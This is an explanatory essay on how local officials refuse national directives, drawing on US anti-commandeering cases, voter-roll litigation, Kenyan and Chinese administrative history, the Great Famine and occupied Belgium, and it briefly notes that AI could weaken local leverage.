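# How state and local officials resist national governments, and what centrally procured AI would change

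## What it means for a local official to refuse a national order

National governments carry out much of their policy through people they did not appoint and cannot easily dismiss, such as governors, mayors, sheriffs, state judges and election officials, and these people sometimes refuse. On 24 July 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) wrote to Shenna Bellows, Maine's secretary of state and chief election official, to ask how the state kept its voter list up to date. The letter was part of a campaign for access to state voter lists that had by then reached at least nine states. Five days later Bellows, a Democrat, announced that Maine would not hand over its data and told the department to "go jump in the Gulf of Maine", the Bangor Daily News (2025) reported. New Hampshire's Republican secretary of state had turned down a similar request the week before.

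The U.S. Department of Justice asked again, this time for the driver's licence numbers, partial Social Security numbers and full birth dates of every registered voter in Maine. Secretary of State Bellows refused again, citing federal privacy law and past government data breaches, according to her office's *Secretary of State denies Justice Department demand for Personally Identifying Information*. The department then sued, arguing in its complaint that accurate rolls prevent fraud and that it has a duty to make sure states remove ineligible voters. Maine won, as did Maryland, whose case was decided by a judge President Trump had appointed (Smyth, 2026, *Federal judge dismisses Justice Department lawsuit seeking detailed voter data from Maryland*). The department sued 30 states and the District of Columbia. By 10 November 2026 it had lost 28 times in a row, according to Childers (2026), *DOJ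 ends winless in voter roll crusade*, published by a news site that a Democratic election lawyer founded. The Hawaii and Idaho cases were waiting on an appeals court.

A central directive is an order, law or policy that a national government wants officials below it to carry out. Refusal is any failure by a state or local official to carry one out, whether open or quiet, from declining to help to active obstruction. The term applies whether or not the official is legally in the right. Bellows refused a demand that the courts found the department had no right to make, but other officials have refused orders that were plainly lawful.

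The national government loses leverage when a local official withholds staff, facilities, records or consent. Maine withheld its voter roll. The administration needed state rolls to check them against federal immigration databases and press states to remove voters, as it planned to do according to CBS News' *Judge strikes down DOJ's policy of reviewing state voter rolls* (2026). In California, the administration needed staff, because it wanted local election officials to set aside thousands of mail ballots from people it suspected of not being citizens. It dropped its lawsuit four days after the Supreme Court declined to step in, Rivas (2026) reported in *Trump DOJ drops California ballot segregation lawsuit after Supreme Court defeat*.

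Local anchoring means the ways an official's selection, career, pay and daily contacts depend on one place rather than on the national government. Maine's legislature elected Bellows secretary of state, so Washington could sue her but could not fire her.

### Federal and unitary states

An official's freedom to refuse a national order depends partly on the constitution. In a federal state, the constitution divides power between a national government and regional ones, and the national legislature cannot abolish the regions or take over their powers by ordinary law. The United States, Germany, Brazil and Belgium are federal. Scholars usually count India as federal too, but it fits the definition only partly because its Parliament can merge, shrink or abolish states by ordinary law. In 2019 it turned the state of Jammu and Kashmir into two territories under closer central control. In a unitary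 state, such as France, Poland or China, regional and local authorities mostly hold powers that national law gives them and can take back. Kenya is harder to place because its 2010 constitution guarantees elected county governments inside an otherwise unitary state.

In the United States, the federal government cannot abolish a state, but cities and counties by default have only the powers their state gives them. A mayor who refuses a federal request may therefore have more to fear from the state government than from the federal government.

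A local official's formal autonomy predicts less about their power than one might expect. *Uncooperative Federalism* (Bulman-Pozen and Gerken, 2009) discusses the law professor Richard Schragger's work on French mayors. Schragger found that mayors in France's highly centralised state were more powerful than American mayors, who had more formal autonomy. Officials in Paris needed the mayors' cooperation to get anything done locally, and the mayors dealt with the ministries all the time, while American mayors came to Washington as supplicants. Schragger acknowledged that part of the difference may have a simpler explanation, which is that French mayors could also sit in parliament, a combination France has since forbidden.

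National governments accept this dependence mainly because replacing local officials is expensive. A government would have to hire its own officials in every county, and the newcomers would know less about the place. Alexis de Tocqueville, who toured the United States in 1831, described in *Democracy in America* how New England's states relied on their towns. The state voted a tax, and the town's own officers levied and collected it. State law required a school, and the town built it, paid for it and supervised it. In France, the government instead lent its agents to the commune. Another reason, in most democracies, is that voters expect to choose their own mayors and governors. In China, by contrast, the Communist Party's central leadership picks the provincial leaders.

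### Four forms of refusal

The mildest form of refusal is declining to help. After Congress widened federal surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, eight states passed resolutions against the act, and five of them declared they would not help enforce the sections they thought unconstitutional. Alaska told its agencies not to assist investigations or share library, medical or financial records without reasonable suspicion of a crime, though federal agents could still investigate there by themselves. A state that merely keeps its own staff out of an investigation usually breaks no law, because the US Supreme Court does not let Washington "commandeer" state officers by ordering them to administer a federal programme. Bulman-Pozen and Gerken's comparison of these resolutions to civil disobedience therefore seems too strong.

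An official can also accept a task and then use the discretion that comes with it against the policy. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets air quality standards, states write plans to meet them, and the agency may take over where a plan falls short. States had to inspect cars for emissions, but several sent in no plan, others set up programmes that did not work, and others would not amend theirs when the agency objected. The EPA never took over, because it lacked the capacity. It had insisted that states use stations that only tested cars, but it eventually let California, and then any other state, use garages that also repaired them.

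Wisconsin did something similar with welfare. Federal law let states apply for waivers for experiments that would serve the aims of the national programme for poor families. Wisconsin obtained more waivers than any other state and used them to build a system with different aims, which ended benefits after two years. Its governor, Tommy Thompson, boasted that the waivers had changed federal law in more than 200 instances, and in 1996 Congress wrote much of the approach into national law. This is a weaker example of refusal than the car inspections, because federal officials had to approve the waivers and some of them wanted the same reform.

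A third form is the lawsuit. In 2014 the Obama administration announced a programme to protect from deportation the parents of US citizens and lawful permanent residents. Texas sued, 25 other states joined, and in 2015 a federal judge blocked the programme nationwide before it could start. The Supreme Court split four to four, which left the block in place. The states needed a judge to stop the programme because federal employees would have run it, whereas in the Maine case the federal government needed a judge because Maine already had the voter list.

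The last form of refusal is obstruction, which can be physical or legal. In 1957 Governor Orval Faubus of Arkansas posted National Guard soldiers at a Little Rock high school to keep out nine Black students who were due to enter under a federal court order. A century earlier, the Wisconsin Supreme Court freed Sherman Booth, an abolitionist in federal custody for helping a man escape from slavery, and declared the Fugitive Slave Act unconstitutional. The US Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1859. Both states directly obstructed federal authority, but for very different purposes, so the form of a refusal is no guide to whether it is good.

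Many cases fall between these forms. Dinan's *How States Talk Back to Washington and Strengthen American Federalism* describes tactics that go beyond lobbying and lawsuits but stop short of nullification, the discredited claim that a state can void a federal law within its borders. For instance, a state can decriminalise marijuana in the hope that federal officials will not enforce the federal ban there. Or it can leave a federal programme, accept the penalty, and wait for Congress to soften the terms.

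### The power of the servant

The older view treats the states as separate sovereigns. In this view, a state can stand up to Washington because it has its own sphere, with its own laws and money, so anyone who values dissent should want that sphere to be large. Scholars of "cooperative federalism" pointed out that states spend much of their time running federal programmes. But these scholars tended to treat a state that resisted from inside such a programme as a problem to fix, like an employee who ignores the boss.

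Bulman-Pozen and Gerken argue that both schools overlooked how working for the national government gives states the power to dissent, and that it does so in three ways.

State officials' most important source of power is Washington's dependence on them to run federal programmes, which gives them some control over how, and how fast, the work gets done. Congress cannot "fire" the states and put federal staff in their place, as the legal scholar Larry Kramer put it. Before a programme starts, Washington can at least threaten to run it alone, but after some years the state's staff have the expertise and the threat is hard to believe. State officials also gain power from dealing constantly with federal administrators of the same programme, because they learn whom to call and how to work the system. Finally, they answer to voters in their state as well as to Washington. Those voters may have elected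 leaders who dislike the national policy, which gives officials a motive to resist and a base of support that Washington does not control.

On this account, a state in a dispute over a programme is dissenting if it tries to change the policy for the whole country, and bargaining if it asks for an exception to suit its own circumstances. Bulman-Pozen and Gerken admit that the distinction is rough and that it is sometimes impossible to tell which a state is doing.

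Bulman-Pozen and Gerken argue that if servants make effective dissenters, judges should be readier to let Washington commandeer the states, since a state that has to run a federal programme can fight it from within. This is risky for the states, because it works only while Washington depends on them. By the paper's own account, a servant has only as much discretion as the master allows, and the master can reduce it. In practice, the cost of taking the work back protects that discretion, as with the EPA and its car inspections. If AI systems let a national agency do the state's share of the work cheaply, its threat to take over becomes credible again, and a state without a sovereign's protections has little left to bargain with. Bulman-Pozen and Gerken also acknowledge that they make only the case in favour. They chose their examples to illustrate the mechanism, so the examples cannot show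 how often it works.

### Many governments at once

James Madison, in *Federalist No. 46*, and Alexander Hamilton, in *Federalist No. 28*, argued that having many smaller governments protects against a national one. These newspaper essays, published in 1787 and 1788, urged New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. Both men were answering people who feared the new government would absorb the states, so they had a strong incentive to understate the danger.

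Madison began by arguing that people would feel more loyal to their state governments, because those governments offered more jobs, handled more familiar affairs, and employed their friends and relatives. If the federal government did something unpopular, citizens might refuse to cooperate with its officers, governors would show their displeasure, and legislatures would invent legal obstacles. This would cause trouble even in a single state, and serious trouble if the state was large. If several neighbouring states felt the same way, the federal government would hardly want to confront them. Madison conceded that justified measures could meet the same resistance as unjustified ones, a point that later admirers of the essay tend to overlook.

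Hamilton argued that state governments make it easier to organise resistance. When the rulers of a single undivided state seize power, the districts have no governments of their own, so people can resist only in scattered groups that are easy to crush early. State legislatures can see the danger coming, already control a working administration, and can plan together. Distance also helps because an army that puts down one state leaves the others free to resist, and once it leaves to fight them, the first can rise again.

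The military half of the argument is weaker now than when it was made. Madison set a federal army of at most 30,000 against nearly half a million militiamen, and Hamilton thought the country would be unable to afford a large army for a long time. The United States now has more than a million people on active duty. The administrative half has held up better, and Tocqueville gave the clearest version of it. In a later chapter of the book (reproduced on the website Owl Eyes), he separated centralised government, the power to decide for the whole country, from centralised administration, the power to carry decisions out in detail. America had the first and almost none of the second. The central government had to rely on agents it often did not control to carry out its decrees, so towns and counties worked as "concealed break-waters" against an oppressive majority. Tocqueville thought freedom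 would soon disappear if one authority held both powers. But he also thought a local body could not hold out against a determined government without the support of custom and public opinion.

The fight over voter lists partly tests the old claim. Bodinson's *United States of America v. Raffensperger* lists Republican-led states such as Utah, Oklahoma and West Virginia among those the Justice Department sued. Georgia's Republican secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, refused to hand over his state's list, citing state privacy law, and a judge dismissed the case against him in September 2026. The department had to sue each state separately, and a victory over Maine would not have given it Georgia's list. This is almost exactly what Hamilton described, with lawyers instead of soldiers. But the cases depended largely on the same few lines of the Civil Rights Act of 1960, so thirty refusals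 may offer much less protection than their number suggests. A single Supreme Court ruling on those lines could undo most of the states' victories together.

Four things support an official's ability to refuse, and each can fail separately. Local ties give the official a reason to side with the people nearby. Law limits what the national government may order and whom it may remove. Control of resources such as police, jails, money and records means that an official's refusal makes the order harder to carry out. Independence from other offices makes it less likely that whatever gets one official to comply will also work on the rest.

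## How ties to a place make officials less willing to carry out orders

An official who receives an unpopular order may lose a promotion or a job by refusing it, or the goodwill of the people nearby by obeying it. Ties to a place give the official more to lose by obeying, and some of them also leave the official with less to lose by refusing.

An official's willingness to carry out orders depends heavily on who chose the official. A national government that fills a post itself can look for someone who shares its aims or needs its favour, whereas Bellows, in Maine, did not owe the job to Washington. The power to end a career matters at least as much, because it lasts as long as the official stays in the post. An American sheriff who angers the president usually has only county voters to fear, while a Chinese county leader in 1959 could lose everything by displeasing superiors.

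Family and future prospects influence officials more slowly. An officer who expects a transfer in two years has less reason to worry about making enemies than one who has children at the local school and plans to retire nearby, because the second officer and his relatives will keep meeting the people he arrested. Daily contact also makes officers reluctant to arrest people for reasons that have little to do with careers, since most people find it unpleasant to jail a man they sat next to in church.

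Embeddedness, the closeness of officials' ties to the people under their authority, consists mostly of family and daily contact. It can make officials less willing to use coercion but also better at it, because contact gives them information that can help the government. An officer who knows a district well knows who is organising a strike and where farmers hide their grain.

Locally elected officials are poor evidence on this point because they usually have all of these ties at once. Countries where the national government appointed every official and could dismiss any of them are more useful, because officials there differed mainly in how well they knew the place.

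### Kenya's provincial administration

Since independence in 1963, Kenya's presidents have governed through a large corps of appointed administrators, long known as the Provincial Administration. These officers set up irrigation projects and built schools, but also policed the opposition. *Regime Threats and State Solutions* (Hassan 2020) studies how three presidents managed these administrators over fifty years.

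Hassan used archives in Nairobi and four other towns to reconstruct about 15,000 postings of some 2,000 officials, according to a review by DeMattee (2021), in *Bureaucrats at Work*. She needed to know officers' ethnicity, which matters a great deal in Kenyan politics, to judge their loyalty to the president and their ties to residents. The files gave only names, so she compiled a dictionary of Kenyan surnames and used it to infer ethnicity.

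Kenya's presidents hired their rivals' supporters as well as loyalists. Coups and rival politicians threatened the presidents more than protests did, so they used government jobs to buy off rivals, as Pearson and Hassan explain in a summary of the book. This left each president with many officers he could not fully trust, and he had to decide where to put them.

The president posted loyal officers with deep local ties in districts that supported him. He wanted residents there to stay content, and an officer who felt bound to them would work hard on their behalf. He sent loyal officers with few local ties to opposition districts, where he wanted coercion. He posted officers of doubtful loyalty wherever they could do him the least harm. Presidents also kept tenures short and posted officers among ethnic groups other than their own, so that the officers would not grow too close to residents.

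Hassan told MIT, where she teaches, that administrators find it hard to coerce a community once they have gone to church and to market with its residents. Officers in opposition areas served shorter terms than their peers, and the local administration there was more coercive under both autocratic presidents and those who had won competitive elections. Rotating officers also meant losing the local knowledge they had built up over years in a district, such as whom to hire to build a school.

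The postings are strong evidence of what presidents believed about embedded officers, but weaker evidence that the presidents were right, since a president might also move officers out of hostile districts to stop them making deals with his rivals. Loyalty and embeddedness are also hard to separate when both depend partly on ethnicity. *The Strategic Shuffle* (2017), Hassan's earlier article on 8,000 local security appointments in the 1990s, explains postings mainly by the area's importance to the coming election and by how much the officer stood to gain if the president won. Still, three presidents accepted worse local services to keep officers and residents apart, and it is unlikely that all three misjudged their own staff.

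### The rule of avoidance

Chinese emperors reached a similar conclusion much earlier. Successive dynasties barred officials from governing their home areas, which historians call the rule of avoidance. Under the Qing dynasty, which ruled until 1912, a county magistrate could not serve anywhere in his home province and usually moved on after a few years. Many magistrates could not understand the local dialect and relied on clerks hired from the area.

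The rule served two purposes: it strengthened control from above and made it harder for local interests to capture the office. *Social Embeddedness, Local Officials and China's Great Famine* (Hu, Yao and You, 2023) notes the same purposes in similar rules elsewhere. A magistrate serving in his home area might have shielded his neighbours from the tax collector, or helped his cousins take the neighbours' land. We can tell from the rule that emperors feared local ties, but not whether they worried more about magistrates protecting their neighbours or favouring their relatives.

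One of its critics, the seventeenth-century philosopher Gu Yanwu, argued that an official who governed the area around his home would treat its people as his sons and its granaries as his own. He meant this as praise, but an emperor could easily have concluded that such an official would be less willing to carry out orders.

Below the magistrate, the emperors used local ties instead of avoiding them. In much of southern China, most of a village might belong to one clan, a group of families with a common ancestor, shared land and a hall for worship. *The costs and benefits of clan culture* (Chen, Fisman and colleagues, 2024) reports that the government required clans to register their members and held the whole clan responsible for disciplining lawbreakers. In return, clan leaders got official recognition. They sometimes protected members from the state, but more often made sure members obeyed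 it.

The Communist Party despised most imperial customs but kept the suspicion of local men. When its armies prepared to move south in 1948, the party already had guerrillas and underground members there, but Mao Zedong doubted their loyalty and competence. By March 1949 he had sent nearly 63,000 officials from the north to run the captured counties. These "southbound officials" took most of the top posts, while local revolutionaries became deputies or got no post. Guangdong was an exception for a few years, with local officials running most of its counties. When they proved unwilling to carry out radical land redistribution, the party replaced them with northerners.

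### Home officials and outsiders in the Great Famine

Ten years later, the southbound policy had created something like a natural experiment in China. Famine killed between 16.5 and 30 million people between 1959 and 1961. Scholars disagree about how badly the harvests failed, but most blame much of the famine on the state's grain collection. Each county estimated its harvest, higher authorities set a quota from the estimate, and officials collected the quota even if the harvest fell short. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to industrialise quickly, many local officials inflated their estimates to please their superiors.

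Hu and colleagues used more than 1,200 county histories to find out where each county's party secretary and governor came from. For each county, they calculated the share of years from 1950 to 1958 in which a "home official", meaning someone from the same province, held one of those posts. In normal years, counties with many home officials and counties with few had almost the same death rates. During the famine, counties that home officials had governed throughout 1950 to 1958 had 10.3 fewer deaths a year per thousand people than counties that outsiders had governed throughout that period. That difference is large, given that the average death rate rose by about 17 per thousand between the years before the famine and 1960, the worst year.

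Home officials seem to have departed from the policy in several ways. Grain collection still fell with the harvest in their counties, but not in counties run by outsiders. Spending on relief and other social needs also dropped less under home officials. They had persecuted fewer people in 1957, when the party purged its critics, so more people who might have objected to bad policy were still free to do so. But they managed the communal dining halls, which wasted a lot of food, no better than outsiders did.

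Yingjing county in Sichuan, whose leaders came from the northern province of Shanxi, is an extreme example of the harm outsiders could do. At the end of 1958, its party secretary reported that output had doubled, when it had fallen by more than a fifth. He reported another doubling in 1959 and won a promotion. The county's death rate reached 151 per thousand.

The party did not assign officials at random, so the counties may have differed in other ways. Hu and colleagues therefore compared counties captured just before the southbound policy began in October 1948 with counties captured just after it, and found a similar effect. This strengthens the evidence but does not settle the matter, because a county captured late may have had more people with links to the old regime, and so harsher purges whoever governed it. "Home" here means the same province, which in China can have tens of millions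 of people, so most of these officials had probably never met the villagers whose grain they collected. That makes the size of the effect more surprising.

Kung and Zhou (2021), in *Political elites and hometown favoritism in famine-stricken China*, found that ties could matter even at a distance. They studied 181 members of the party's Central Committee, whom regulations barred from working in their hometowns. Prefectures, which rank between provinces and counties, had about 46,500 fewer deaths for each additional member born there. The effect was strongest for members who worked in central planning and dealt with grain transfers. In Henan, the only province with detailed figures, the state collected as much grain as ever from counties with a native on the committee, but sold more back to them. Attachment to a birthplace apparently saved many lives, but it also favoured some hungry places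 over others.

### Clans as shields and as instruments

In the villages, local ties came through clans, but who paid an official also mattered. The state paid commune officials, who searched fields and houses for hidden grain, while the village paid the leaders of production teams, who had good reason to hide it.

In *Clans and calamity*, Cao, Xu and Zhang (2022) measured clan strength by the number of genealogies a county's clans had compiled before 1950, relative to its population. Using death rates from more than 1,400 counties, they found that the famine was milder where clans were strong. A one-standard-deviation increase in clan strength went with 1.41 to 1.85 fewer deaths per thousand people each year, or 16 to 21 per cent of the average rise in mortality. They estimate that roughly two million more people would have died if every county had had half as many genealogies. Jinwen Wu,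 working under Xu's supervision, later repeated the analysis with slightly different figures and reached the same result.

Strong clans did not grow more grain than weak ones, so Cao and colleagues looked for the explanation in how much villages handed over. Provinces with more genealogies gave up a smaller share of their harvest. Interviews from Anhui province describe how this could happen. Village leaders refused to endorse absurd estimates or hid part of the crop, and they ignored villagers who ate unripe grain in the fields, which the state strictly forbade. Some also listed imaginary workers on state projects to draw their rations. All of this required a leader willing to risk his career and a village where nobody would inform on him.

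Chen and colleagues found the opposite, that strong-clan counties suffered more. They used a broader measure of clan strength, which combined genealogies with protected ancestral halls, land suited to rice, and location in the south. Their stand-in for mortality was the number of surviving children born in the famine years, which fell about a third further in strong-clan counties than in weak-clan ones.

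The two studies differ partly because Cao and colleagues treated each county as separate evidence, while Chen and colleagues treated counties in the same province as linked. They linked them because the history that produced strong clans affected whole regions at once. When Chen and colleagues looked at genealogies alone, they too found slightly lower mortality in strong-clan counties, but the link was far too uncertain to count as a finding. If they had treated counties separately, the margin of error would have been a seventh as large and the link would have looked solid.

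But Chen and colleagues' own famine result is fragile too. It is only marginally significant, and of the four signs of clan strength, only location in the south has a clear effect by itself. The party had also sent most of its outsiders to the south, so some of the apparent effect of clans may be due to outside officials. Chen and colleagues raise this possibility but could not test it because they had no records of where village leaders came from. They describe Sanbaoli, a village of 296 people in Anhui where strong clan ties did not help. An outsider took charge, exaggerated the harvest, forbade villagers to eat unripe crops and stopped them from leaving. By November 1960, 220 of the villagers had starved.

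Chen and colleagues have firmer evidence from a few years earlier. When the state forced farmers to surrender their animals to collectives in 1955 and 1956, many farmers slaughtered them instead, but most farmers in strong-clan counties did not. Clans already shared land and work, so their members may have minded collective farming less. Chen and colleagues favor a different explanation, that clan leaders pressed their relatives to comply in order to stay on good terms with the government. They suggest that the same leaders later helped to collect too much grain. Mao wanted to destroy the clans, and clan leaders may have been especially zealous because they feared for their positions.

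I find neither reading of the famine fully convincing by itself, and there is no need to choose one for the whole country.

 Some clan leaders probably hid grain while others collected it, depending on how much they had to fear from above.

### Brussels and Antwerp in 1942

The German military administration in occupied Belgium relied on Belgian officials because it had too few staff. In June 1942 it ordered the cities to distribute the yellow stars that Jews now had to wear. Jules Coelst, the acting mayor of Brussels, refused on behalf of the mayors of the Brussels area. Antwerp's administration handed out about 15,000 stars and listed the Jews who had not collected theirs, according to The Brussels Times' *The Year of Silence*.

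That summer, Antwerp's police went much further. On 15 August they helped the Germans seize about 1,000 people (Van Goethem 2006, *La convention de La Haye, la collaboration administrative en Belgique*). A second raid failed on 27 August because some policemen had warned Jews in return for gifts. The Germans then ordered the police to arrest 1,000 Jews or go to prison, and the police delivered about 1,150. In September, policemen joined another raid without being threatened, and 1,422 people were seized.

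Refusing would have been less dangerous than this suggests. The Germans had often accepted refusals from Belgian officials who cited Belgian law or the Hague Convention, the treaty on the conduct of war and occupation. In July 1941, the head of the military administration acknowledged in writing that Belgian police could decline to take part in arrests. Yet every Antwerp policeman called up in the summer of 1942 reported for duty, according to The Forward's description of a later book by Van Goethem.

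Older research found that the Germans deported at least 65 per cent of registered Jews from Antwerp and 37 per cent from Brussels. *The ‘Antwerp specificity’. Differences in deportation numbers* lowers the Antwerp figure to 56 per cent, still well above the Belgian average.

The refusals in Brussels can explain only part of this gap. The Germans carried out one large raid in Brussels and four in Antwerp, and the early ones in Antwerp came as a surprise. The Germans had already forced many of Antwerp's Jews to move to the province of Limburg, and they took more Jewish men from Antwerp for forced labour in France than from any other Belgian city. Antwerp's Jews also lived closer together, which made them easier to find. The Brussels authorities also did not resist consistently. Van Goethem found that from 1940 to 1942 Antwerp's officials behaved much like their colleagues in Brussels, Liège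 and Charleroi, and that all of these cities had actively carried out anti-Jewish measures.

The case is evidence against the view that local ties always protect people. The police in both Antwerp and Brussels worked for their city, but what mattered was whom they regarded as their neighbours. Only about 8 per cent of Antwerp's Jews had Belgian nationality in 1942. Most Jews in Brussels were foreigners too, so nationality alone cannot explain the difference between the cities. Hostility towards Jews was stronger in Antwerp, where one Catholic priest in eight helped Jews escape, compared with one in two in Brussels. A policeman who made arrests in Antwerp probably had fewer friends and fellow parishioners who would reproach him for it than one in Brussels.

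### Protection and capture

Studies of the Indian Administrative Service, the elite corps that runs India's districts, show how home ties affect officials' work in peacetime. The service assigns each new officer to a state, sometimes the officer's own, and most officers spend much of their careers there. Rikhil Bhavnani and Alexander Lee found that officers serving in their home states used their local knowledge to provide more public goods, such as schools, but only where residents could hold them to account by reading about what they did and complaining about it.

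Guo Xu, Marianne Bertrand and Robin Burgess reached a less favourable conclusion about officers serving in their home states. They compared these officers with those sent elsewhere, using assignment rules that give officers little choice of state. People who dealt with the home officers rated them as more corrupt and less able to resist improper political pressure, especially in states where corruption was already common. These ratings don't prove wrongdoing, but they are what the rule of avoidance would lead one to expect, since officers at home have relatives who want favours and local politicians know how to reach them.

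The two findings are compatible, since an officer can build more schools and still give the contracts to relatives. Local ties may also help in emergencies. Hu and colleagues cite another study by Guo Xu, which found that towns under Indian district officers had fewer deaths in the 1918 influenza pandemic than towns under British ones, because the Indian officers provided more relief.

Ties seem to protect people when the official depends on the residents an order would hurt. A team leader in a Chinese village ate from the same harvest as everyone else, and his relatives would starve if he handed it over. Ties lead to capture when the official depends mainly on a few powerful locals, who may gain from an order that harms their neighbours or may want favours unrelated to national policy. Ties do little to protect people whom the official's own circle sees as outsiders, as in Antwerp.

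How secure the local leader is in his post also matters. A government that can remove him at will may use his influence for its own ends, as Chen and colleagues think happened with the clans, because relatives who trust him will comply when he does. A leader who shares his neighbours' losses is more likely to use that trust to resist. In 1978, villagers in Xiaogang, in Anhui, illegally divided their commune's land into family plots, and their example helped start China's agricultural reforms. Most of them belonged to one kinship group, and the man who began the division was both a leader of that group and the head of the production team.

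## Legal protection: what Washington may not order state officers and courts to do

An official who refuses an order risks retaliation from the national government, but in the United States the law removes much of that risk. Congress can pass laws that bind private citizens everywhere and override conflicting state laws. But it may not order a state's officers to carry out a federal program or order its legislature to pass a law. State judges have less protection, because the Constitution explicitly binds them to federal law.

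### Fugitive slaves

The rule began in a court decision that favoured a slave catcher, Edward Prigg. Margaret Morgan grew up in Maryland, where her parents' owner let the family live much as free people but never formally freed them. She married a free Black man and moved to Pennsylvania in 1832. In 1837 Prigg and three other men came to take her back for the owner's heir. A local justice of the peace refused to handle the case, so they took Morgan and her children to Maryland without the certificate that Pennsylvania law required. Pennsylvania convicted Prigg of kidnapping.

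The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842). Justice Joseph Story wrote that the Constitution gave owners a right to recover people who had escaped, and that only Congress could regulate how they did it. Story reasoned that because the duty belonged to the national government, that government had to find the means to perform it. State magistrates could help if they wished, unless their own legislature forbade it. Chief Justice Roger Taney objected to this part of the opinion, arguing that most states had very few federal judges, so the federal law would be almost useless without state help.

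In 1843 Massachusetts forbade its judges and officers to help recover fugitive slaves and closed its jails to slave catchers, after more than 60,000 people signed a petition about a fugitive held in Boston. Several other Northern states passed similar "personal liberty laws" in the 1840s.

Congress responded with the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, which created a federal enforcement system. It set up federal commissioners to hear owners' claims, and paid them ten dollars for sending a person back and five for letting the person go. Marshals could be fined $1,000 for refusing to make an arrest, and could order bystanders to help. The system worked, but it was expensive. The government needed soldiers to hold back the crowds when it returned one man, Anthony Burns, from Boston in 1854.

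Some states then did more than withhold help. An 1855 Massachusetts law gave alleged fugitives a right to a jury trial, which federal law denied them, and provided for the removal of state officials who took part in their return. Story's opinion protected laws that barred state officers from helping, but it gave little support to a state that tried to hold its own trial of a federal claim. In 1860 South Carolina listed the personal liberty laws among its reasons for leaving the Union, without distinguishing between the two kinds.

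### Radioactive waste, handguns and sports betting

The modern rule dates from *New York v. United States* (1992), a case about low-level radioactive waste, such as contaminated clothing and hospital supplies. Only three states had disposal sites, and they no longer wanted to take every other state's waste. In 1985 Congress passed a plan that the states had largely negotiated among themselves. It offered payments to states that made progress toward arranging disposal. The three states with sites could charge more to states that did not make progress, and eventually refuse their waste. A state that still had no arrangement by 1996 would have to take ownership of the waste produced there or pay for any harm that followed.

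New York chose possible sites in two rural counties, met fierce local opposition, and sued. The Supreme Court upheld the payments and the restrictions on access but struck down the ownership provision by six votes to three. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reasoned that Congress could not order states to take ownership of the waste or to regulate it, so it could not make them choose between the two. The Constitution's framers had given Congress power over individuals because the previous system, in which Congress made demands of state governments, had failed. O'Connor also worried that if Congress could make a state choose the dump site, voters would punish state politicians for a federal decision.

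New York's officials had supported the plan, but O'Connor answered that the division of power exists to protect citizens, so officials cannot waive it. Justice Byron White, in dissent, thought it perverse to defend the states by striking down a bargain they had asked for. His objection is strong as a matter of policy, since the states had found a solution to a problem none of them could solve alone.

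*Printz v. United States* (1997) extended the rule from legislatures to individual officers. The Brady Act of 1993 required background checks on handgun buyers. Until a national computer system was ready, local police chiefs and sheriffs had to make a reasonable effort to find out whether each sale was legal. Two sheriffs, Jay Printz in Montana and Richard Mack in Arizona, objected to doing federal work.

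The sheriffs won five to four. Justice Antonin Scalia found almost no early federal laws that gave orders to state executive officers, and took this as a sign that nobody thought Congress had the power. He argued that Washington would become far stronger if it could use the police of all fifty states for free. He also argued that the Constitution makes the president responsible for carrying out federal law, and that Congress could weaken the office by handing the work to thousands of sheriffs whom the president does not control. Scalia refused to weigh the usefulness of the background checks against the burden on the sheriffs, however small.

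Justice John Paul Stevens replied in dissent that Hamilton, in *Federalist No. 27*, had expected state officers to help enforce federal law. He also asked what would happen in an epidemic or a terrorist attack, when local officers might be the only ones available. He predicted that the rule would enlarge the federal bureaucracy, since Washington would have to hire people to do what it could no longer order state officers to do. Justice Stephen Breyer noted that Germany, Switzerland and the European Union have their member states carry out central laws, and that many people there think this protects local independence. Bulman-Pozen and Gerken argue for commandeering on similar grounds.

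The sheriffs' victory had little effect on gun sales. Most police chiefs and sheriffs kept doing the checks voluntarily. In November 1998 the FBI's computer system took over the task, as Congress had always planned, so Washington no longer needed local officers to do it.

In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court considered whether Congress could forbid a state to change its own law. A 1992 federal law said that states could not "authorize" sports betting, which New Jersey wanted to allow to help its struggling casinos and racetracks. After the courts rejected a state law that licensed betting, New Jersey repealed part of its old ban instead. The sports leagues argued that Congress had not ordered the state to do anything, only told it what not to do. Justice Samuel Alito called that distinction empty. If Congress had passed the 1992 law a little earlier, a state that already banned sports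 betting would have had to keep its ban, while a state without one would not have had to adopt one.

Alito also explained that a federal law must regulate private people to validly override state law, for example by forbidding anyone to run a betting business. A law addressed only to state governments is a command to them, whatever Congress calls it. This part of the opinion has mattered more than the part about gambling, because several federal immigration laws apply only to state and local governments.

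Conservative justices wrote most of these decisions, and the politicians who now rely on them are often Democrats. The law professor Somin (2026), in *Trump Loses Two More Sanctuary City Cases*, uses the same legal argument to defend immigration sanctuaries, which restrict help with deportations, and conservative "gun sanctuaries," which refuse to help enforce federal gun laws.

### New Jersey's order on state property

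On 11 February 2026 Mikie Sherrill, New Jersey's Democratic governor, signed Executive Order 12. It barred state departments from letting federal immigration officers enter the nonpublic parts of state property to enforce civil immigration law, or use the property as a base or processing site. Neither ban applied if the officers had a warrant from a judge. Without one, they could still enter areas open to the public on the same terms as everyone else.

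The Justice Department sued twelve days later. It said the state had acted with the "clear objective of obstructing" the president, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ sues NJ over order limiting ICE presence on state property* (2026). It argued that courthouses screen visitors for weapons, so arrests are safer there than in the street. The department also said it used state property to transfer and process people in custody.

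Judge Georgette Castner dismissed the case on 4 September. The government had argued that the order conflicted with the immigration laws as a whole, but Castner (2026), in *United States of America v. The State of New Jersey*, went through them one by one and found that they allow states to help but do not require it. The laws require federal officers to take certain people into custody and remove them within 90 days, but they do not require a state to supply the building. Federal agents can also issue a detainer, which asks a local jail to hold someone for them to collect. The federal appeals court for the region ruled in 2014 that jails may refuse these requests, although the regulation says that the jail "shall" keep the person for up to 48 hours.

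The government argued more broadly that the order made its work harder. Every refusal does that, so if that made a refusal illegal, the rule against commandeering would protect nothing. Castner quoted an earlier ruling about California: "refusing to help is not the same as impeding."

A state can still break the law by controlling what the federal government does, or by treating it worse than others in the same position. Castner reasoned that New Jersey was acting as an owner deciding who could use the back rooms of its own buildings, not as a regulator telling federal agents how to make arrests elsewhere. The federal government pointed out that state and local police could still use the buildings. But only the federal government may enforce civil immigration law, so New Jersey could not have favoured anyone else doing the same work.

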